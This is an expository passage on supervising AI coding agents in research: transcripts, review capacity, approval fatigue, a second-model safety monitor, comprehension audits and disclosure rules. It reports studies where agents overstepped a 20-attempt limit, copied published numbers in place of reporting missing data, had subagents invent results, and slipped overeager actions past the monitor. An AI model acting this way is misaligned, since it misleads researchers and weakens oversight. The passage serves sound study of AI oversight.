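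Transcripts can show influences that are not visible in the data or code. In the simulated employment trials, for example, the request for a "compelling, defensible finding" appears only in the prompt. Barnes adds that readers could look for misconceptions in a researcher's prompts, and that a record of which model was used would help if someone later discovered a bias in it.

The first drawback of transcripts is their size, since the transcript of a long session may include the contents of every file the agent opened and everything its programs printed. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) publishes all its transcripts but records only the size of each tool's output. Readers can recover what the review agents saw by rerunning the recorded commands on the published code and checking the output sizes, because the same command on the same files always gives the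 same output. This works less well for the agent that edited files during the study, because readers can't reproduce the intermediate versions of those files exactly. A training run may also give slightly different numbers each time, so the leaf researcher should keep its full output.

Privacy is a harder problem because prompts and outputs can contain patient data, passwords or a colleague's unpublished ideas. Vaibify can remove parts of a transcript, but Barnes advises researchers to read it themselves before they publish it. Researchers who want to keep their instruction file private can publish its hash instead. Yin and colleagues recommend hiding the content of a private record but leaving its entry in the log, because readers otherwise can't tell private evidence from missing evidence.

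Records can also go missing by accident. *Scientific Agents* (2026), a test of system prompts for scientific tasks, reports having full transcripts for 412 of its 420 agent runs. Of these, 393 were saved at the time and 19 were recovered later from cloud storage. Another eight recovered files did not match the recorded results, so the study set them aside. It released neither the transcripts nor the evaluation code, and it acknowledges that readers can't independently audit its estimates.

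Somebody also has to read what researchers publish. Paci accepts that his proposal means more work for authors and reviewers. He suggests that software could do part of the review, but he leaves it to others to develop that software.

Even with a complete transcript, others may be unable to repeat the work. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends archiving all inputs and outputs because a commercial model's behaviour can change while its version name stays the same. Paci points out that a log cannot restore a model once the company withdraws it. Researchers can archive an open-weight model and run it again years later, which is a reason to choose one when others will need to repeat the agent's work and not just inspect it.

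## What human reviewers catch, and who answers for the result

Complete records help only if somebody reads them, and a researcher doesn't have more time to read when her agents produce more. When they produce more than she can review, she can go on approving everything while examining less and less of it.

### More work for the same reviewers

The most detailed measurements come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can discuss and approve before it is merged into the program. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set the goal of using AI to help double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached this goal in the tenth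 month, when about 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-written.

Compared with early 2025, the number of pull requests had grown by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automatic reviews by AI rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, these rates give roughly the following numbers:

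| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Together, the reviewers commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, and the median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month. But each person's capacity for close reading had hardly changed, so almost nine in ten of the additional pull requests got either an approval without comments or no human review.

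Software quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss incidents, undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The measures are even less reassuring for research, because customers complain when a program crashes, but nobody will complain that a leaf classifier's accuracy is 91.0% instead of 91.4%.

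Other software projects show similar habits. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members, perhaps because they chose easier tasks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that leading open-source AI projects now produce more code and receive fewer human review comments per line.

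Checking also takes time, which people easily leave out when they estimate how much time an agent saves them. In a 2025 trial, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 experienced developers. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now old, and METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, pointed towards a speed-up. That result is very uncertain, because many developers avoided submitting tasks that they might have to do without AI. The 2025 trial therefore doesn't show how fast today's agents are, but the developers' misjudgement of their own speed is a good reason for researchers to time their work, including the checking.

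### When approval becomes a habit

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A 93% acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that users are inattentive. If 93 of 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will accept 93. To measure attention, someone would have to insert requests that users should refuse and count how many they accept. But the rate does explain how accepting becomes a habit. Users who accept nearly every request learn to expect harmless ones, and a dangerous request appears in the same window with the same button.

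Many users eventually stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed interactive Claude Code sessions by people who had signed up after September 19, 2025.

| Behaviour | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which beginners inspect each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, was less impressed and noted that experienced users don't intervene much more often than beginners.

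The data fit Anthropic's interpretation but don't establish that experienced users catch more errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%, and stopped the agent in 17% because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some stopped it because they had enough help to continue alone. Claude itself classified these reasons, and nobody compared the interruptions with a list of mistakes that users should have noticed. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough for a user to watch, unlike twenty training runs overnight.

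Anthropic's auto mode replaces many human approvals with a second AI model. This model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, it blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly lie between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action.

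Auto mode protects files, passwords and shared machines much better than it protects results. On a shared computing cluster, for example, it is meant to stop an agent that was asked to cancel "my job" from cancelling the job with the most similar name, which could belong to someone else. But it allows edits inside the project folder without consulting the second model, because the user can inspect them later through version control. If a researcher has not protected her evaluation script, she has to find any changes to it herself.

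### What each kind of review can reveal

"A person reviewed it" can describe four different activities.

| Review | What the person examines | Errors it can reveal | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving actions | A command or an edit before it takes effect | Deletion of data, access to held-out photographs, use of someone else's account | A permitted command that computes the wrong thing |
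| Reading code | Scripts and the changes to them | Typed-in results, a smaller test set, weight decay that is never switched on | Faulty data, or a number copied from the wrong run |
| Checking results | Tables, logs and a rerun | Missing runs, misattributed numbers, implausible values | A mistake that the rerun repeats, or analyses that nobody recorded |
| Judging interpretation | The question, the comparison and the claim | An unfair baseline, the wrong outcome measure, an exaggerated conclusion | False numbers that the reviewer takes as given |

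In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, Suwannik (2026) gave Claude Code eleven published algorithms from fields such as network security and bioinformatics and asked it to beat the results in each paper. Claude Code reported success in all eleven cases, each within a working day. Suwannik did not audit the code line by line or run it outside the agent's session, and therefore calls the results preliminary.

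Human scrutiny exposed several problems even without a code audit. The agent had misidentified dataset files and used a synthetic dataset without mentioning that either needed checking. In other experiments, Suwannik judged the agent's chosen dataset too small to be reliable and told it to switch. A person can find such errors by asking where the data came from, even if every line of code is correct.

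Someone had to judge how to interpret the result of the network security experiment. The agent reported that its method had more than doubled the rate at which a network was defended successfully. But the original simulator was proprietary, so the agent built a simplified one, tested 50 networks instead of the paper's 200, and compared its results with the published ones. Someone could rerun the code, get the same number and still not know whether the new method is better, because the two methods were never tested on the same simulator.

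In an experiment on graphs, the prompt allowed up to 20 attempts, but the agent had not beaten the paper's result by then and kept going until it succeeded on attempt 38. A limit in the harness would have stopped it at 20. A reviewer who sees only the successful script can't tell that 37 attempts came before it, so can't allow for selection.

**Reviewers notice what surprises them.** Two user studies, done before coding agents were common, looked at people who already knew data analysis. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) found that they often relied on quick sanity checks of the data. In *How Do Data Analysts Respond to AI Assistance?* (2023), analysts preferred suggestions that matched their own plan and background and were reluctant to accept others. Some relied too much on the assistant and didn't take the time to assess its suggestions critically.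 An error that confirms the researcher's hypothesis is therefore especially likely to survive her review. If she expects augmentation to help, she will probably investigate a table that shows it hurting and accept one that shows the gain she hoped for.

Missing analyses are hard to notice for the same reason. Alizadeh and colleagues compared their two agents' work on an immigration question with earlier work by human teams and found 32 analytic decisions that appeared in the human models but in neither agent's models. Six of these were decisions to include particular Eastern European countries. Nothing in the agents' code would draw attention to these omissions. To notice them, a reviewer needs to know the field or to have written down beforehand what a reasonable analysis should include.

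Reviewers may also find fewer errors when they use AI. In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility in Quantitative Social Science*, Brodeur and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that checked published papers. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT for help, and others guided ChatGPT while it did most of the work. The teams without AI found the most major errors and the AI-led teams the fewest. This suggests that a capable assistant doesn't automatically make a team more critical, though the study used 2024 models and the ranking may not hold for current agents.

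### The case for watching closely

Many of the choices that spoil a result look like technical details. In the leaf projects, these included a halved batch size, a smaller test set and 360 photographs left out because a program detected no leaf. A researcher who approves a sensible plan and later reads a tidy table may never learn of them.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed Claude Code use between October 2025 and April 2026, covering about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which code to write and which commands to run. Each user message set off about ten actions. To catch a bad execution decision before other work depends on it, a reviewer has to check the steps between the plan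 and the result.

Close supervision also keeps the researcher able to judge the agent's work. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. A researcher who has never watched her cropping program fail won't know that needles are a problem, so she won't think to ask about pines at the final review.

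Steering seems to matter most when work goes badly. Anthropic counted any of the 400,000 sessions as a verified success if an AI model judged that the user had achieved the goal and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. Among sessions that had run into trouble, 15% of those by experts on the task were verified successes, compared with 4% of those by novices. These figures call for caution because the AI model rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user.

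### The case for fewer, deeper reviews

Reviewers who spend their attention on harmless requests have less left for important ones. Suppose the leaf researcher has two hours for supervision and the agent asks for permission 240 times. She can give each request 30 seconds, which is enough to see that a command runs the training script but not to check whether the script is correct. If she instead spends one hour on the plan and the evaluation script and the other on the results, she can trace every number in the table to a log.

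The software company's figures support this argument. When the number of items per reviewer doubled, reviewers commented on about as many items as before and approved the rest without comment. More approval requests would probably have led to more approvals rather than more comments.

Frequent approval can also give everyone a false sense of control. Bodkin and colleagues argue that it is meaningless to approve AI-written work without understanding it. They propose comprehension audits for companies that develop advanced AI, in which independent auditors choose a piece of work and question the people responsible for it:

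1. The auditors read the code, results and development history before they announce the audit. The meeting follows soon afterwards, so that the contributors can't learn the material just for the occasion.
2. In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, the contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it fails and how they reached the results. They may use AI to find and display files but not to analyse them or produce answers.
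3. At least one person must be able to explain each important aspect. The contributors need a thorough understanding of the design, the code and the process, and good familiarity with the findings. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does when nobody in the field can.
4. If they fail, any release that depends on the work stops until they have remedied the gap. The failure should not count against them in performance reviews.

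Nobody has shown that such audits prevent errors. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation, so the mere possibility of an audit may help. In a small laboratory, a colleague could act as the auditor and test whether the leaf researcher understands the work she approved. He might ask her to explain, without consulting the agent, why the program keeps some photographs whole, what the evaluation script does with a missing label, and which result would have changed her conclusion.

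Auditors can't question people about everything, so the proposal relies partly on random samples. If a share *f* of the work would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding a failure | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 9 | 17 |

A researcher can apply the same arithmetic to the numbers in a long paper. If a quarter of them are wrong, checking 17 at random will almost certainly find an error. But if only one of 100 numbers is wrong, 17 random checks have a 17% chance of including it. Random checks can therefore reveal a careless workflow, but they are likely to miss an error in one decisive number. The researcher should always check the numbers behind her main claim and use random checks for the others.

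### Choosing where to spend attention

The evidence for both close supervision and deep reviews is indirect, because the studies of review and approval concern software and none compares the two approaches on the same research project. The studies suggest that approving every action is the worst use of a researcher's time, because she will agree to nearly everything and the requests rarely show what matters scientifically. A sandbox and deny rules can block dangerous actions more consistently than she can.

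The strongest argument for watching an agent closely is that small execution decisions still need attention, although approval points for changes of scope cover many of them. *Treadstone* (2026), which presents a multi-agent platform for data analysis, suggests the useful principle that future tools should make it easy to steer an agent and harder to accept a conclusion on which later work will depend. For example, a researcher could redirect the agent with one sentence at any time, but could accept a result only after opening the log and writing down why she believed it.

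The researcher should watch more closely when she is new to the method or when the agent is working with an unfamiliar kind of data. The Kempner Institute adds that more capable and autonomous agents need more careful review, because people tend to trust fluent output too much. Better agents make fewer errors, but those that remain are likely to be harder to see, and a reviewer who has found nothing wrong in twenty reports will probably read the next one less carefully.

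### Responsibility and disclosure

Research institutions, publishers and funders largely agree that people answer for the result. An AI system can't be an author, because it can't take responsibility for a paper, and a human author can't excuse a false number by saying that an agent produced it. The Kempner Institute's handbook notes that arXiv, the server on which many scientists publish papers before peer review, holds authors fully responsible however they generated the content. The rules differ more in what they ask authors to disclose:

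- **The European Commission.** The April 2025 edition of its *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* asks researchers to say which AI tools they used substantially and how. Where relevant, they should also make prompts and outputs available. The guidelines are not binding. They treat help with interpreting data as potentially substantial, unlike basic help with writing.
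- **The US National Institutes of Health.** A notice from July 2025 deals with grant applications. NIH does not regard an application that AI has substantially developed as the applicant's original idea, and it limits each lead investigator to six applications a year.
- **Nature Portfolio.** Its journals ask authors to document the use of a large language model, normally in the methods section. Authors don't have to declare AI-assisted copy editing.
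- **ICLR.** For its 2026 meeting, this machine-learning conference required authors to disclose any use of language models and held them responsible for false or misleading content. It could reject a paper without review for a violation.

These rules change often, so a researcher should read the current version before submitting. A coding agent that writes the analysis and runs the experiments clearly does more than copy editing, so she would do well to disclose its use wherever she submits.

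"We used AI to assist with coding" would satisfy some of these rules but would give readers almost no information. The statement by Shin and colleagues is a better model. It names each AI model, the software they used it through and the day they switched versions. It also lists the agents' tasks, the checks that every result had to pass and the errors that these checks caught. One error was a statistic on how often two players made the same decision, which wrongly included moments when the player had no ammunition.

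The leaf researcher could be just as specific in her statement. She could report that an agent wrote the cropping and analysis programs, carried out the ten training runs and drafted the text. She could add that she approved the plan, ran the final evaluation herself and checked every cell of the table against the logs, but that the evaluation script was the only code she read line by line. Knowing which code she had not read closely would help readers decide where to look for errors.

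A statement like this describes the checking but doesn't prove that anyone did it well. It also doesn't transfer any responsibility to the reader. Suwannik says that researchers must disclose AI assistance and remain responsible for any false claim in the work. Under the US misconduct rules, what the researchers knew and checked can help separate honest error from recklessness.

When a paper has several authors, each may assume that somebody else has understood the part that the agent did. They should also agree to apply the standard that Bodkin and colleagues set for audits, so that at least one named author can explain each important part of the paper without asking the agent. If none of them can explain the evaluation script, for example, the paper isn't ready to submit.

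## What supervised and long-running workflows have delivered

Few studies follow a research project to its end, and the five here differ widely in how closely people supervised the agents. Zimmer and colleagues report on their own projects with coding agents, as does Suwannik. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) used published analyses in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, which is separate from the immigration experiment described earlier. In the oldest of the five, *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) built a system that tries to improve on a published method and then writes its own paper.

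| Study | What people did | Who judged the output | What the study compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmer and colleagues | Approved a plan and could redirect the agent, but left the longest session alone for over 20 hours | The designers, with checks that the agents wrote | New methods with older ones |
| Suwannik | Corrected the dataset or target in several of eleven projects | Claude Code, with some questioning by Suwannik | New programs with published results |
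| Kirgis and colleagues | Repaired the harness, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing | Authors of the two original papers | A second model and harness on one question |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Nothing during the runs | An answer key from manual runs | Two agents, each with and without the published paper |
| Miyai and colleagues | Prepared the starting papers and picked 3 of 18 results | AI reviewers and the designers | Papers from other automated systems |

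Only Zimmer and colleagues and Suwannik steered the research itself, so the other three studies are mostly evidence about agents working alone.

### Gains over a baseline

In their longest session, Zimmer and colleagues had an agent work on Muon, an optimizer for training language models. Muon stores one extra number for every parameter, while the usual optimizer, AdamW, stores two. The team asked the agent whether Muon would do better if it used the memory this saves.

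The agent ran more than 40 experiments on a small language model with 124 million parameters, changing one thing at a time. It measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words that remain likely candidates for the next one (lower is better). Two changes helped. Rescaling Muon's stored values before its main processing step lowered perplexity by about 3%, and adding weight decay lowered it by about 2%. Together they lowered it by about 5%, close to the 4.9% expected if the two effects were independent (1 − 0.97 × 0.98). The agent also found a version that needed no extra memory and still lowered perplexity by about 4.8%, although the task had not required one.

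The 5% gain somewhat overstates the agent's contribution. About two of the five points come from repairing the baseline by adding weight decay, a standard technique that the reference code for Muon lacked. The agent also chose its best configuration by the same validation perplexity that it reported, which favours lucky results. It repeated the work with other random seeds, so luck probably explains little of the gain. Zimmer and colleagues point out that the experiments used one model architecture and one dataset, and that they can't guarantee the combination is new. The agent had found three papers with similar ideas.

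Another of their projects shows how misleading it can be to test only one model. It concerned quantization, which stores a model's parameters with less precision to save memory. The method processes each table of parameters column by column, and the agent studied whether the order matters. A better order lowered perplexity by 20% in one model, 74% in another and 0.1% in a third.

Suwannik's eleven successes in eleven attempts deserve more skepticism. The search favoured papers that were easy targets, with public code and data and programs that run within 30 seconds. Suwannik then prompted Claude Code to pick a measure and dataset with "clear potential for improvement", try up to twenty times and stop as soon as it beat the published figure. Luck can't explain the largest gains, such as a reported 193-fold speed-up, but with up to twenty tries it could explain a small gain in accuracy. In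 some projects, the new method also did worse on measures the agent had not picked.

Miyai and colleagues built a system with a similar stopping rule, which allows up to 50 attempts to beat the baseline. They concede that some of its solutions may have worked by chance and might fail on other datasets. A single final test on held-out data would expose many such cases.

### When there is no score to beat

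An agent working on an open research question has no given test for when it has succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues took two such questions from papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. The first was whether changes to a language model's parameters can control its personality traits separately. The second was how to build an alarm for when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new, unlabelled data. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days in OpenClaw, an open-source harness, with $3,000 for model use plus credits for graphics processors.

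The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. People patched a bug in OpenClaw, allowed 24 more hours and asked for a more readable text. The original authors then reviewed both papers as they would conference submissions and rejected them, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

In the alarm project, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none beat simpler methods, and concluded that no internal signal could beat them. Its reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents had started with ideas much like the authors', but they tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data and gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours. The agent on the personality question had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after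 five.

Kirgis and colleagues had tried to keep the agents from committing to a direction too early. An agent could not start writing its paper in the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged its exploration sufficient. The agents still committed too early despite this approval step, and criticism didn't change their direction either. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

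The human reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. Some team members are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But a rerun of the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex showed similar weaknesses. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and had little left for a large experiment or the paper.

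A supervisor who checked the personality project after five hours would have found a narrow choice of method and more than 100 hours left, and could have sent the agent back to the ideas it had skipped. The experiment can't show whether that would have saved the paper, because nobody gave the agents scientific direction during the runs.

### Errors that checks caught

The agents' papers were weak, but Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a conclusion more attractive. They checked by reading the agents' logs and code, partly with the help of AI. Before the runs, seven of eleven colleagues had predicted p-hacking or selective reporting. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and provided a script to reproduce every result.

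The logs contained five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented a result. The coordinating agent had instructions to double-check its subagents' work and caught all five, so none reached the final draft. This is encouraging evidence for a simple safeguard, but it doesn't give a catch rate, because the count would not include errors that both the coordinating agent and the people reading the logs missed.

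Zimmer and colleagues describe a more reliable check, because there was an independent answer to compare with. Their agent was extending a program that finds the best combination of yes-or-no choices, such as which power stations to switch on. The program saves time by ruling out choices that would cost too much. Suppose a solution can add at most 10 to the current cost estimate and still beat the best one found so far. If station A adds at least 6 and station B at least 7, either can be on alone, but both together would add at least 13, so the program can rule out that pair. The existing version tested one choice at a time, and the agent worked out a rule for pairs and larger groups.

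Before adding the rule to the program, the agent tested it on small problems by listing every possible solution, and found that it had reversed an inequality. The mistake would have made the program rule out permissible choices and might have made it miss the best solution without any error message. After the correction, the program found the same optimal value with and without the rule in all 33 test problems. The rule reduced the number of cases examined by up to 18.9%, but the agent also reported that most problems showed no reduction and one had a 26-fold overhead.

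Few research questions have small versions with a complete list of answers. Zimmer and colleagues acknowledge that a person still has to inspect proofs written in ordinary language, and that subtle errors in code can invalidate a conclusion. Their agents could also pursue a poor direction for too long, or return to failed approaches after the harness had summarised the context. Zimmer and colleagues describe the reports as records of progress that are not ready for publication. The designers chose which six projects to present, so the collection doesn't show how often the workflow fails.

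Miyai and colleagues' system automatically converts its ablation results into finished tables, so the writing agent doesn't have to copy the numbers. They report that this significantly reduced transcription errors, but give no figures. This is informal support for Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who expect that inserting numbers from result files would prevent most misattribution.

Their experience also shows why someone has to compare a paper with its files. A team member who knew the starting paper well examined each candidate's text, code and results before choosing the best one. For one starting paper, the chosen candidate had received a score of 6 out of 10 from an AI reviewer. Two others had scored 6.25 and 6.50 but contained more invented numbers and claims. The system used Claude Sonnet 4, so its error rates are out of date.

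### Why the two papers looked more honest than the benchmark

The clean logs seem to conflict with *Into the Unknown*, in which 114 of 135 papers by unsupervised agents failed the integrity check. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote both papers that Kirgis and colleagues examined, but it also failed the benchmark's check on all 15 problems, so a better model can't explain the difference.

Chance is also an unlikely explanation if the two studies applied the same standard. Even if Opus 4.8 passed the benchmark's check 20% of the time, a generous assumption after 15 failures, it would pass twice in a row only 4% of the time. But two papers are far too few to establish that misrepresentation is rare. Even if 78% of such papers contained it, two in a row would be free of it about 5% of the time (0.22²).

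The instructions may have helped, because they required the coordinating agent to check its subagents, and it caught five errors. But the benchmark's agents also knew the integrity conditions and checked their own work, without much success. The difference between the tasks may matter more. Kirgis and colleagues left the method open and accepted negative results, so an agent whose ideas failed could report that and still deliver a paper. *Into the Unknown* required agents to meet detailed conditions and document each step, which gave them more to leave unfinished or misreport.

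The best-supported explanation is that the studies tested for different things. Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception that made a result more appealing. The benchmark's judge failed a paper for any unsupported number, inaccurate description or missing disclosure, whether or not it made the result look better. The human reviews suggest that the two papers might not have met this stricter standard. One reviewer noticed that the main text and an appendix gave incompatible descriptions of the alarm's decision rule, so at least one may not have matched the code. The reviewer of the personality paper thought its results came from choices made after the fact.

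Someone could test this explanation by applying the benchmark's seven categories of violation to the personality project, whose logs and files are public. If the project's paper failed too, the difference in standards would explain much of the apparent conflict. Until someone runs this test, the clean logs aren't sufficient reason to conclude that an instruction to double-check is enough.

### Reproducing a result with and without the answer

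Alizadeh and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of working conditions. They collected the data and code behind 54 social science papers and wrote 221 tasks, such as reporting a coefficient from a particular table. To make sure that a wrong answer was the agent's error, they ran the code by hand three times and kept only results that matched the paper every time. They also included ten tasks that nobody could complete because the necessary data were missing. The correct answer to these was "No Data", which the instructions explicitly allowed.

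Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, each went through all the tasks three times without human help. They could not search the web, and research assistants had removed titles, authors' names and other identifying information from the files.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tasks, same prompt | 93.4% | 47.2% |
| Correct tasks, extra guidance for Codex | – | 62.1% |
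| Papers with every task correct | 78.0% | 35.8% (with guidance) |

The extra guidance covered how to deal with missing packages, wrong file paths and similar obstacles. It raised Codex's share of correct answers by 15 percentage points, so written instructions can help when they cover steps the agent would not take by itself. Even with the guidance, Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of tasks, and about a quarter of the answers it did give were wrong.

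All these figures apply to code that already works, so they probably overstate how well the agents would do with the incomplete files many researchers leave behind.

Both agents correctly answered "No Data" every time on the ten impossible tasks. Alizadeh and colleagues then repeated the experiment with one change, adding the published paper to the files. In another version, they also told the agents to try "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select results close to the published ones.

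| Correct "No Data" answers, out of 30 | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code only | 30 | 30 |
| With the published paper | 19 | 27 |
| With the paper and a request to match it | 21 | 18 |

Claude Code gave a false answer in 11 of 30 cases when the paper was available. The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper when they should have reported that the data were missing. Such an answer looks like a successful reproduction because it matches the published result, even though the agent did no analysis.

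Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the errors in the last row to the request to match the paper. For Claude Code, providing the paper was enough to cause the errors, and adding the request made no clear difference. Codex did considerably worse with the request than with the paper alone, so the wording may have contributed to its errors. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only ten different tasks.

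Having the paper did slightly improve the agents' accuracy across all 221 tasks, and it helped Codex get past technical obstacles. A researcher can keep most of this benefit by describing the files and their run order to the agent but withholding the results. She can then compare the agent's numbers with the published ones herself.

### The comparison that would settle more

None of these five studies compared how many false results the same agent produced on the same tasks with and without approval points, or with and without an audit trail. Zimmer and colleagues describe how their agents behaved before and after a new rule, but only informally. In the comparison described earlier, the version of HLER without human decisions also had different program code.

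A better test could follow the example of the experiment with the published papers, which changed one condition at a time and had known answers. To test approval points, researchers could randomly assign similar projects to two groups. In one group, the agent would work alone until it submitted its report, while in the other it would stop for a person to approve the plan, any exclusions, changes of scope and the use of held-out data. People who didn't know which group a report came from would then compare every claim with the logs. The researchers would also have to record the supervisors' time, because a small improvement might not justify many hours of work.

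Audit trails need a different test, such as the one Yin and colleagues propose, which compares reviewers who have the records with reviewers who don't. If researchers planted errors in the projects beforehand, they would also know what share each group missed.

Testing approval points would take a lot of expert time. If supervision lowered the share of papers with integrity violations from 84%, the rate in *Into the Unknown*, to 60%, researchers would need about 54 independent projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At two hours per project, supervising one group would take 108 hours, not counting the time needed to check the reports. Smaller tasks, such as reproducing one table, would take much less time, but they would leave out the long chains of decisions in which approval points should matter most.
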